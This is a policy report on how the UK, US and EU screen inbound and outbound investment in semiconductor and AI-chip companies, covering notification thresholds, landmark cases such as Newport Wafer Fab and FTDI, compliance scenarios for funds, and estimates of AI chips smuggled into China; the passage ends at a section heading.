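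In July 2025 the UK government proposed a semiconductor sector that would merge computing hardware with the chip parts of advanced materials. The draft in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) also names products that the current definitions omit or cover only vaguely, including chip-design software, signal processors and the converters that link digital chips to sensors. Some respondents asked ministers to exclude mature technology. Ministers refused because chips are dual-use and many other critical technologies depend on them, according to the government's response, published in March 2026 under the same title.

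The new sector needs secondary legislation, which ministers promised for later in 2026 and which was still outstanding on 28 September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. Until it takes effect, the 2021 definitions apply. The change should make little difference to accelerator start-ups, because buying into one requires notification under either version. It matters more for sellers of chip-design software, and for data centres, since the same package would bring every data centre that a third party operates into scope.

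### How large is the stake?

A buyer must notify when its shares or votes rise above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026). It must also notify if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs.

These percentages come from company law. Shareholders need 75% of the votes to pass a special resolution, for example to rewrite the company's constitution, so anyone with more than 25% can block one. A holder of more than 50% can pass ordinary resolutions, including one to remove a director.

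A fund has to notify only when its stake crosses a threshold, so going from 20% to 26% requires notification but going from 26% to 49% does not. Start-ups often raise money through loans that later convert into shares, and the duty then normally arises when the loan converts, not when the fund makes it. The duty applies whatever the fund's nationality, so a London pension fund buying 26% of an accelerator company has to notify just as a Beijing fund would.

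### Deals the government can call in

Ministers can also "call in" a deal that nobody had to notify, if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. This power covers every sector, and it extends to stakes of 25% or less if they give the buyer "material influence" over the company's policy, for instance through a board seat and a large share of the votes.

The power covers assets as well as companies. An asset can be land, a machine, or an idea with economic value, such as a chip layout, source code or a trade secret. A buyer gains control of an asset if it can use it, or use it more than before. A licence can give a buyer that control, so a chip designer that licenses a processor core to a foreign customer may need to consider investment law as well as its export licence.

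Nobody has to notify the purchase of an asset, but the parties can do so voluntarily to find out whether ministers will intervene. A company that doesn't notify saves a few weeks but risks intervention later. Ministers have six months to act after becoming aware of the deal, and normally no more than five years after it happened. The five-year limit does not apply if a buyer completed a notifiable deal without approval.

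### Time limits and penalties

The statutory clock starts when the Investment Security Unit accepts a notification as complete. That took 11 working days on average in 2025–26, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Officials then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts another 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and further if the buyer agrees. On these figures, a simple deal takes up to about eight weeks and a difficult one can take more than five months:

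11 + 30 + 30 + 45 = 116 working days

Approval can take even longer because the clock stops while officials wait for answers to formal questions, which they are asking more often, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published*.

A notifiable deal completed without approval is legally void, so the fund has paid for shares it does not own. Any vote it cast with them is open to challenge. The fund can apply to ministers for retrospective validation of the deal.

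Completing without approval is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Officials can instead impose a civil fine of up to £10 million or 5% of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that officials identified 42 potential offences in 2025–26 and imposed no penalties. Buyers also made 42 applications for retrospective validation that year, so most of the cases probably involved investors who learned of the rules late and reported themselves.

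### How often the government intervenes

The figures below cover April 2025 to March 2026. They come from the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), except the number of mandatory notifications, which comes from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| **Notifications received** | 1,324 |
| **of which mandatory** | 1,135 |
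| **Deals called in** | 60 |
| **Final orders** | 9 |
| **Deals blocked** | 1 |

A final order is the legal document ministers use to impose conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it. The other eight orders let the deal proceed with conditions. Typical conditions, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*, include security checks on staff and buildings, and a duty to tell the government before taking certain steps.

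Final orders fell from 17 the year before, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026*. The share of reviewed notifications that ministers call in has stayed between 4.4% and 4.5% for three years, so the fall does not show that they have become more relaxed. Six of the 60 call-ins concerned deals that nobody had notified and that officials found by monitoring the market, according to Bristows' *NSIA Report No 5*.

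Chip deals are a small part of this work, since 58% of notifications concern defence. But RUSI's figures add up to seven deals blocked or unwound between 2022 and March 2026, five of which concerned chip technology.

### The British chip cases

| Target | Buyer | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University of Manchester vision sensor (licence)** | Beijing Infinite Vision Technology | July 2022 | Blocked |
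| **Pulsic, Bristol** | Super Orange, Hong Kong | August 2022 | Blocked |
| **Newport Wafer Fab, South Wales** | Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent | November 2022 | Ordered to sell 86% |
| **HiLight Research, Southampton** | SiLight, Shanghai | December 2022 | Blocked |
| **Graphcore, Bristol** | SoftBank, Japan | July 2024 | Sale completed, no final order |
| **FTDI, Glasgow** | FTDI Holding, owned by Chinese funds | November 2024 | Ordered to sell 80.2% |

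The Manchester licence was the first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, although it did not involve buying a company. The university had agreed to license a sensor in which every pixel has its own small processor, so the chip can analyse an image without sending it elsewhere. Such a sensor would suit factory robots and drones that have to find their own targets. The government said in its notice that the technology could help to build military capabilities.

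**Pulsic** sold software that helps engineers lay out circuits. Ministers feared that a buyer of the company could use the software to design advanced chips for military purposes, or tamper with it to alter other companies' designs without their knowledge. An export licence would not have dealt with the second risk, because the customers might have been in Britain and the damage would have come from an ordinary software update.

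**Newport Wafer Fab** is the most disputed case. Nexperia already owned 14% of the factory, which mainly made simple silicon chips for cars and power supplies. It bought the rest in July 2021, before the Act took effect, but the Act lets ministers review deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. They called this one in after ten months and ordered the sale six months later. They were mostly concerned that the site might go back to working on compound semiconductors, which are useful in radar, and that it might give Nexperia access to the expertise of other chip companies in South Wales. Nexperia's defenders could fairly say that it had saved a struggling factory and was then made to sell it because of work the factory was not doing. The American company Vishay bought the site for $177 million in March 2024 and announced a year later that it would invest £250 million there.

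**Graphcore** had raised about $700 million from investors and was reportedly sold to SoftBank for around $600 million. Its accelerators are far closer to the concerns behind the AI chip controls than anything made in Newport, but SoftBank is Japanese and already controlled Arm. The government must publish a notice of every final order but need not publish one for deals it clears, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The public therefore cannot read why ministers allowed this sale.

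### FTDI in court

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) makes chips that connect equipment to a computer's USB port, and these fall far below any threshold for AI chips. But industrial equipment contains a great many of them, and the UK government feared disruption to critical infrastructure as well as the transfer of British technology to China, according to Silicon UK's *UK Rejects Chinese Plea Over Divest Order For Scottish Chip Firm*.

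The buyer, FTDI Holding, is a British company. Five Chinese partnerships connected to a state-owned investment company are behind it, according to Akin's *Challenging Final Orders Under the NSIA*. FTDI Holding bought its 80.2% stake on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force.

The head of the Investment Security Unit learned on 23 May 2023 who had taken control of FTDI, and ministers called in the deal on 22 November, according to Clifford Chance's *UK High Court Upholds NSIA Order to Divest on National Security Grounds* (2025). That was on or about the last day of the six-month limit. FTDI Holding argued that the notice had come too late, but the court disagreed and upheld the order to sell on 25 July 2025.

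According to Lexis+'s *High Court dismisses judicial review challenge to FTDI divestment order*, the court agreed with FTDI Holding on one point, that the final order did not give the reasons the Act requires. It let the order stand anyway, so the company still had to sell.

The only earlier challenge, by LetterOne, had also failed. Ministers had ordered LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders, to sell a British broadband company. The court confirmed that judges review how ministers reached a decision, not whether it was right, according to Covington's *Five Takeaways from the First Court Challenge* (2025). This limit makes sense when decisions depend on secret intelligence, which judges are badly placed to assess. It also means an investor's only real chance to argue about the risk is before the order, when the investor may not know exactly what worries officials.

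### The United States: the buyer's country matters

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also had the power to review smaller stakes in companies with "critical technologies", if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions, or access to non-public technical information. Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because a deal that CFIUS has cleared is normally safe from later intervention, whereas CFIUS can review an unfiled deal many years after it closes.

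In the United States, filing is compulsory for some critical technology deals. If the target would need a US licence to export its product to the investor's country, and the investor gets control or one of the rights above, the parties must file at least 30 days before completion. The same test generally applies to anyone who owns 25% or more of the investor. Filing is also compulsory when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the deal. The penalty for not filing is up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

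Suppose an Austin start-up designs an accelerator with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, which 3A090 covers. Exporting the chip to the United Arab Emirates requires a licence but exporting it to Norway does not, so an Emirati fund taking a board seat has to file and a Norwegian one does not. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Singapore to the licence list on 19 November 2026, the rule was about shipments, but it presumably also created a filing duty for Singaporean funds. British investors can qualify for an exemption from compulsory filing.

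This test is better targeted than the British one. CFIUS received 325 filings in 2024, compared with more than 1,100 notifications in Britain in 2024–25, according to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*, although the American economy is about eight times larger. But an investor has to classify the target's technology correctly under export law before it knows whether it must file, and a young company may never have done that work.

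The best-known American case about programmable chips began in November 2016, when Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by Chinese state money, agreed to buy Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. Oregon-based Lattice makes small, low-power FPGAs, most of which a customer could import without much trouble. CFIUS could not find conditions that satisfied it, and the companies took the case to President Donald Trump, who blocked the sale on 13 September 2017. The US government cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the importance of a trustworthy chip supply and its own use of Lattice products.

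Less than two weeks later, Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination, the British designer of graphics processors, for £550 million. Imagination sold its American processor business, MIPS, to another buyer, which kept that business out of CFIUS review. British ministers had weaker powers at the time and let the purchase go ahead. Today the buyer would have to notify the government, and after the decisions on Pulsic and FTDI, ministers would be very unlikely to clear the deal without conditions.

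### The EU: national decisions and a new common minimum

EU member states decide for themselves whether to allow a foreign investment. Under Regulation 2019/452, a government that is screening a deal must tell the Commission and the other member states about it and consider their comments, but it can overrule them. The regulation did not require member states to have a screening law, and 14 had none when it entered into force in April 2019, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. All 27 now have one, and Cyprus was the last, in April 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026).

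A replacement, Regulation 2026/1386, appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). The main change for chips is that every member state will have to require prior approval for foreign investments in companies active in semiconductors. The requirement also covers AI, quantum technology and dual-use items. Member states can add stricter rules. They must also be able to call in deals that nobody notified for at least 15 months after completion, and in some cases for up to five years, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026).

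The new regulation requires every member state to screen chip deals but leaves the final decision with the national government. A government that is too keen on the investment to refuse it can therefore approve the sale of a chip designer, even if other member states that depend on the designer's products object.

The **Elmos** case shows why the reform also covers foreign investors who buy through a company inside the EU. In December 2021 Elmos, a German chipmaker, agreed to sell its Dortmund factory for €85 million to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese parent. The factory made chips for cars using a decades-old process. German officials at first indicated they would approve the sale, but the cabinet blocked it on 9 November 2022, a week before the British order on Newport. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, argued that Germany had to protect its technological and economic sovereignty.

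Germany could act because its own law took account of Silex's parent company. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Hungarian case about a gravel quarry, that the 2019 regulation generally did not cover buyers established in the EU, even if they had foreign owners. The new regulation expressly covers foreign investments made through EU subsidiaries, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

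**Nexperia in the Netherlands.** On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, the company that had been forced to sell the Newport factory. It used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a law for securing essential supplies in an emergency, which no government had invoked before. The Act let the minister block or reverse company decisions, such as moving production or know-how abroad. The government did not take the shares, although many reports called this a seizure. Nor did it use investment law; Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, had bought the company years before the Netherlands had a general screening law. Separately, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, over concerns about how he ran the company.

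China responded by stopping exports of Nexperia chips from its factory in Dongguan, and European carmakers began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Blocking a sale before it happens is much less disruptive than controlling the owner afterwards, particularly once that owner has half the production line in another country.

### One deal in three places

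Suppose a private fund from Abu Dhabi wants to buy 26% of a start-up, with a seat on the board. The start-up designs an accelerator with a TPP of 8,000. The table shows whether the fund must notify the government if the start-up is in Bristol, Munich or Austin, and how changing one detail would affect the answer.

| Deal | Bristol | Munich | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abu Dhabi fund, 26%, board seat** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
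| **The same fund, 24%, board seat** | No, but ministers can call it in | Yes | Yes |
| **The same fund, 26%, no special rights or technical information** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Norwegian fund, 26%, board seat** | Yes | No | No |
| **Local fund, 26%, board seat** | Yes | No | No |

In Bristol, the fund crosses the 25% threshold in a company that designs processors, so it notifies the government and waits for approval. In Munich, the threshold for chip companies is 20%, and it applies only to buyers from outside the EU and close partners such as Norway. The German authorities have two months to decide whether to open a full review, which normally takes up to four more. These rules may soon change, because Germany has said it will adopt the EU changes early, according to Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. Rules also vary within the EU. The Dutch threshold for the most sensitive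 technologies, for example, is 10%, and it applies to Dutch buyers too.

For the Austin company, the percentage the fund buys hardly matters. The fund has to file because exporting the chip to the Emirates requires a licence and the board seat gives the fund influence over the company. It could file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which can take 90 days or more. If the fund gave up the board seat and any access to technical information, it would not have to file.

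A sensible fund would make approval a condition of the contract and agree who pays the bills while waiting for it. Even with approval, the Bristol company would need to apply to the Export Control Joint Unit for an export licence before emailing its chip layout to the new director in Abu Dhabi.

### Are the rules worth the trouble?

The British annual report gives plenty of statistics but does not explain individual decisions, an omission that Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* criticises. CFIUS is even more secretive because American law keeps its filings confidential. Governments answer that fuller reasons could reveal intelligence or commercial secrets. That is a good reason to withhold evidence but not the type of risk, which the notices on Manchester and Pulsic described in a few lines. The court's finding in the FTDI case suggests that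 British ministers have sometimes told even the buyer too little.

The Cabinet Office says the Act applies equally to all buyers "regardless of origin". This is true of the duty to notify, and British-linked buyers were involved in 52% of call-ins in 2025–26. But six of the seven buyers that ministers had blocked by March 2026 had Chinese links, and the seventh was LetterOne. That record gives investors a useful guide to which buyers ministers are likely to block.

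The government cites its clearance rate of 95.6% as proof that the burden on business is low. A critic could use the same figure to argue that more than a thousand companies a year wait weeks to hear that their deals raise no concerns. Both have a point, since officials must review some harmless deals to find the few risky ones, but the British rules catch a lot of harmless ones. Exempting purely British buyers from the duty to notify would help, but only if officials could trust the ownership details, since a buyer can be British only on paper, as FTDI Holding was.

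Reed Smith (2026) argues that the sector definitions are so technical that most businesses will still need a lawyer to understand them. The government has promised better guidance. In its consultation, 86% of online respondents said they understood how the Act works, but there were only 36 of them and 39% were law firms. The planned reforms will not change the workload much. The government expects between ten fewer and 35 more mandatory notifications a year, and Taylor Wessing (2026) doubts that the total will fall noticeably.

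The criticism that these rules deter investment is the most serious one for a chip start-up and the hardest to test. British notifications rose by 16% in 2025–26, and buyers withdrew from only four deals after a call-in, so investors are not staying away in large numbers. But most of those notifications concerned defence, and there are no statistics on funds that invested elsewhere because of the rules. The US government seems to accept that this is a real concern for friendly investors, since the Treasury announced a faster route for some of them in May 2025.

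American companies bought both the Newport factory and Elmos's Dortmund factory after the earlier sales were blocked. Littelfuse paid Elmos about €93 million, €8 million more than Silex had offered, but that sale closed three years after the first agreement. A factory with regular customers can wait that long, but an accelerator start-up with six months of cash cannot, so a slow decision can harm it as much as a refusal.

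## When investing in foreign chip firms is restricted

A US programme that took effect in January 2025 bars American venture funds from buying a stake in a private Chinese start-up that designs a chip as fast as Nvidia's A100. A British or French fund can make the same investment, normally without permission from its own government. The EU has only asked its member states to review past deals, and Britain has no dedicated rules.

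### Why stop an investment that moves no goods?

Export controls cover chips, software and technical information, but an investor can help a chip company without sending it any of these. When the US government issued its outbound investment rules, the White House's *Addressing U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) argued that China was exploiting American investments to develop technology for its military. Paul Rosen, then the Treasury official in charge of investment security, said the aim was to stop benefits "beyond just capital", according to Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment*. An experienced investor can introduce a start-up to customers, help it hire engineers and reassure other investors.

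Walden International, a San Francisco venture firm, was an early investor in the Chinese foundry SMIC. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on SMIC's board until 2018, and for much of that time he ran the chip-design software company Cadence. All of this was legal. Few Chinese investors could have offered SMIC the same knowledge of the industry.

The case for the American programme depends mostly on investors' contacts and expertise, which are much harder to measure than their money, because a start-up that loses an American investor can often find a Chinese one. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion.

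### Who has to follow the American rules

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to every "U.S. person". The term covers American citizens and green card holders wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

An American company or fund manager must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign businesses it controls from making prohibited investments, and must report their notifiable ones. Control means holding more than half of the shareholder or board votes. A fund's general partner or investment adviser also counts as controlling the fund, even if it has little of its own money invested.

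The company receiving the investment is usually in China, Hong Kong or Macau, but it can be elsewhere if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. Investors have to make reasonable enquiries, so a fund that never asks how fast a start-up's chip is cannot defend itself by saying it did not know.

### Prohibited and notifiable deals

The main chip categories are:

| What the Chinese company does | Prohibited | Notifiable |
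|---|---|---|
| **Designs chips** | Any chip that reaches the performance limits in 3A090.a | Any other chip |
| **Makes chips** | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors; the more advanced memory chips | Most other chips |
| **Packages chips** | Advanced packaging, such as stacking dies | Other packaging |
| **Makes tools** | Chip-design software; equipment for volume chip production | None |

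The first row uses the US export list's limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. If BIS changes those limits, the investment ban should change with them. The rule refers only to "performance parameters", so the export list's exclusion for consumer chips may not apply to investments in a gaming-card company.

The notification requirement has no minimum chip performance, so a stake in a Chinese company that designs chips like the H20, small FPGAs or washing-machine controllers is notifiable. But the deal is prohibited if the company is on the Entity List or one of several other US government blacklists.

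The investor notifies the Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes and does not have to wait for clearance. The Treasury may reply only with an electronic receipt. Officials therefore learn about the deal but have no chance to stop it before it closes, unlike under Britain's screening of inbound investment. For a prohibited deal, the investor can ask the Treasury for a national interest exemption.

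### The exceptions

The most important exception is for publicly traded shares. The Chinese GPU designer Biren has been on the Entity List since October 2023, so an American fund could not have bought a private stake in it after the programme began. Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the programme does not stop an American from buying its shares on the exchange. Buying shares from another investor gives the company neither money nor advice. The exception does not apply if the buyer gets rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders, such as a board seat.

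Other exceptions cover share awards to employees, investments under binding commitments made before January 2025, and some passive investments in funds. The rules also exclude ordinary bank loans, unless they give the lender a share of profits or similar rights.

### The first penalty

The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, so an illegal investment of $10 million could bring a penalty of up to $20 million. The fixed sum was $377,700 for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). The Treasury can also force the investor to sell. A deliberate violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

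The first penalty was for a much smaller deal. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify the Treasury, which fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The deal was legal. The Treasury discovered it through routine monitoring and did not explain how it calculated the fine, according to *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News.

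The fine was more than twice the investment and about half of the 2025 maximum, which is severe for missing paperwork. It shows that American fund managers need to know about small deals by their Chinese affiliates.

### Congress makes the programme law

The programme began with an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. On 18 December 2025, the defence act for 2026 put it into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. It lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com.

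The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, and Venezuela while the Maduro government lasted, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme. The Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

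On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules to implement the Act. The public can comment until 7 December, and the final rules are due by 13 March 2027. The existing rules apply until then, and the new ones will not be retroactive, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

The proposal would widen the chip rules considerably. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* lists high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and optical components for data centres among the new prohibitions. Investments in makers of older chipmaking equipment would become notifiable. The current rules exclude such equipment if it is only for testing or packaging.

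The change for AI is larger still. At present, investment in a Chinese AI developer is prohibited only if its system is for military or surveillance use, or took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, with a lower limit for biological data. The new rules would prohibit investment in any company that develops an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Investment in a start-up whose chip is slow enough to require only notification would therefore be prohibited if the start-up also developed AI software.

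The proposal would also prohibit a notifiable deal if the Chinese company or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies. But it would exempt deals of $50,000 or less and keep an exception for stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). China's foreign ministry responded that the United States should stop interfering in normal business.

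### The EU's review

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The recommendation is non-binding, according to Reuters. It covers deals since 1 January 2021, including those made through subsidiaries or investment vehicles in other countries. National authorities may ask investors for information, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Calls on Member States to Review Outbound Investments*.

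The EU's review of outbound investment covers every country outside the EU, so it applies equally to French investments in Californian and Shanghai chip companies. Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) contrasts this with the American focus on China. The EU's approach avoids accusing one country before the evidence has been gathered, but officials may spend much of their time on deals that raise no concerns.

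Member states filed interim reports in July 2025, and final reports were due by 30 June 2026. The Commission planned to use them to decide whether the EU or its members should do more. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), written before the June deadline, found no details of a possible EU screening system and noted that investment policy is still mainly a national matter.

A ban would also be legally difficult. The EU treaties protect the movement of capital to and from the rest of the world, and all member states have to agree before the EU can roll back that freedom. The Commission could argue that direct investment belongs to trade policy, where a qualified majority is normally enough, but a government that opposed the ban would probably challenge this in court.

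### Britain's limited powers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 was written mainly for purchases of British companies and assets. It can apply to a foreign company only if that company operates in the UK or supplies customers there. The Act therefore doesn't cover a London fund's purchase of 15% of a Shanghai chip designer that has no UK operations or customers.

The Act matters more when an investment abroad also transfers technology. For example, if a Bristol company gives a chip layout to a new joint venture in Shanghai in return for shares, ministers can call in the deal because the layout counts as an asset. Government guidance of May 2024 explains how the Act can apply to outward investment, but it created no new duty to notify. The July 2025 consultation on the Act covered the sectors subject to mandatory notification and did not address this gap.

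A British investor can give a Chinese chip company money, introductions and business advice without approval, as long as no controlled technology is transferred and no sanctions apply.

The US government wants its allies to go further. The COINS Act encourages US officials to help allies develop similar programmes, and the current rules let the Treasury exempt some deals involving countries that have such programmes. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners on the subject, partly because American investors complain that foreign competitors can make deals they cannot.

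### One fund with three partners

Suppose an American, a Briton and a French citizen run a venture fund in London as partners. They have equal votes, and the management company is British. They want to pay $10 million for 15% of a private Shanghai start-up that designs AI accelerators, has no British business and isn't on any blacklist.

Whether an investment in a foreign chip firm is restricted depends on the chip and on who takes part in the decision. The table compares two chips. The first has a TPP of 8,000, which is above the limits in 3A090.a, and the second has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.5, which is below them.

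| Fund | Chip with a TPP of 8,000 | Chip with a TPP of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **British manager, American partner helps to decide** | The American breaks US law | No US notification |
| **British manager, American partner stays out** | Allowed | No US notification |
| **American manager** | The manager must block the deal | The manager notifies the Treasury |

If its manager is British, the fund is neither a US person nor under American control. But an American may not "knowingly direct" a foreign fund into a prohibited deal, so the American partner must not vote on or recommend the investment, work on the documents, or negotiate with the start-up. The other two partners can then go ahead, provided they act from outside the United States. If the French partner approved the deal while visiting New York, the same ban would apply.

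If the start-up sells the slower chip but is already designing the faster one, the fund should treat the deal as prohibited. It has to check again at every funding round, because each purchase of shares is a new transaction.

An American pension fund that commits $20 million to the London fund, knowing that the London fund is likely to invest in Chinese chip companies, can itself break the rules when the London fund buys into the start-up. It can avoid this by getting a binding promise that its money will not go into such deals. A passive backer that commits no more than $2 million does not need the promise. The American partner's own money in the fund needs the same check, even if the partner takes no part in the decision to invest.

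If the US Treasury adopts its proposal, an American partner who helps decide whether to invest in the slower chip will have to notify the Treasury personally, which is not required now. A London fund might then keep its American partner out of every Chinese chip deal, including legal ones, to save trouble.

Neither the British nor the French partner needs approval at home for the investment. French officials may ask about it as part of the EU review.

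### How much American money went in, and when it stopped

In 2021 Rhodium counted 58 deals in China's chip industry involving American investors between 2017 and 2020, more than twice as many as in the previous four years. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in February 2024 that five American venture firms, including Walden, had invested more than $1 billion in Chinese chip companies since 2001. That is equal to about 2% of the Chinese government's 2024 chip fund, although even small early investments can be important to a start-up.

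Total American venture investment in China fell long before the rules, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, Rhodium estimates. President Biden signed the executive order in August 2023, and the programme started in January 2025. Investors had other reasons to leave: Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies, long pandemic lockdowns, and the growing difficulty of listing Chinese start-ups in New York. Some may also have expected restrictions, since Congress was already debating them in 2021.

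The overall decline in venture investment does not show when investors left the chip industry, because American chip deals were increasing up to 2020 while total venture investment was already below its peak. There is even less evidence for Europe, where the Commission asked for its review partly because nobody had collected the figures.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the Treasury received about 100 notifications, covering both chips and AI, in the first 21 months of the American programme. Some Americans are therefore still making deals that the rules permit. The figure excludes prohibited deals that investors abandoned and permitted ones that they failed to report.

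The rules also cannot restrict some of the expertise. Sequoia Capital, one of the five firms the committee investigated, announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business, which now invests independently as HongShan. The Chinese partners kept the skills and contacts they had built over 18 years with the American firm.

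## How controls are evaded and enforced

A licence system relies on buyers to tell the truth about who will use a chip and where. Since 2022, Chinese buyers have obtained large numbers of restricted AI chips through companies that lied about this. Nobody has an exact count, but central estimates have risen from hundreds of chips in 2023 to hundreds of thousands.

### How many chips have reached China

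The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

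CNAS based its 2024 smuggling estimate on reported cases. It simulated two kinds of smuggling: small orders through shell companies and large orders through cloud companies that send some of their chips on to China. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate combines two calculations. One adds up known cases of diversion and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the quantity each is likely to sell.

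The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If known cases accounted for 200,000 H100-equivalents in China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible.

Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Nvidia has since said it found nearly all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If that is right, the total falls by more than a third.

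The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks how many chips factories make and where they go, and finds that far more leave the factories than data centres outside China report having. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China.

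Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which assumes one kilowatt each. A complete server needs more, about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 or 1.8 per B200:

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 1.15 million H100s

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.8 kW ≈ 830,000 B200s, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
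|---|---|---|---|
| **CNAS** | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| **ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI** | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| **Epoch AI** | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| **SemiAnalysis** | To 2026 | More than 1.5 GW | Roughly 1.15 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, by the conversion above |

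Much of the difference comes from the periods covered and the units used. Epoch AI's count for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it includes 2025, when smugglers moved many B200s, each counted as more than two H100s.

SemiAnalysis sells its model to subscribers, so outsiders cannot fully check it, but some of its evidence is public. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia have declared values averaging $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI accelerators.

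Legal trade could explain part of the Taiwanese gap, because licensed H200s also come from Taiwan and pass through the United States. It does not explain the expensive servers arriving from Malaysia, because the easier American licensing policy covers only shipments from the United States. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The figures are good evidence of large-scale diversion, but they cannot be used to count chips because the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

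### False users and third countries

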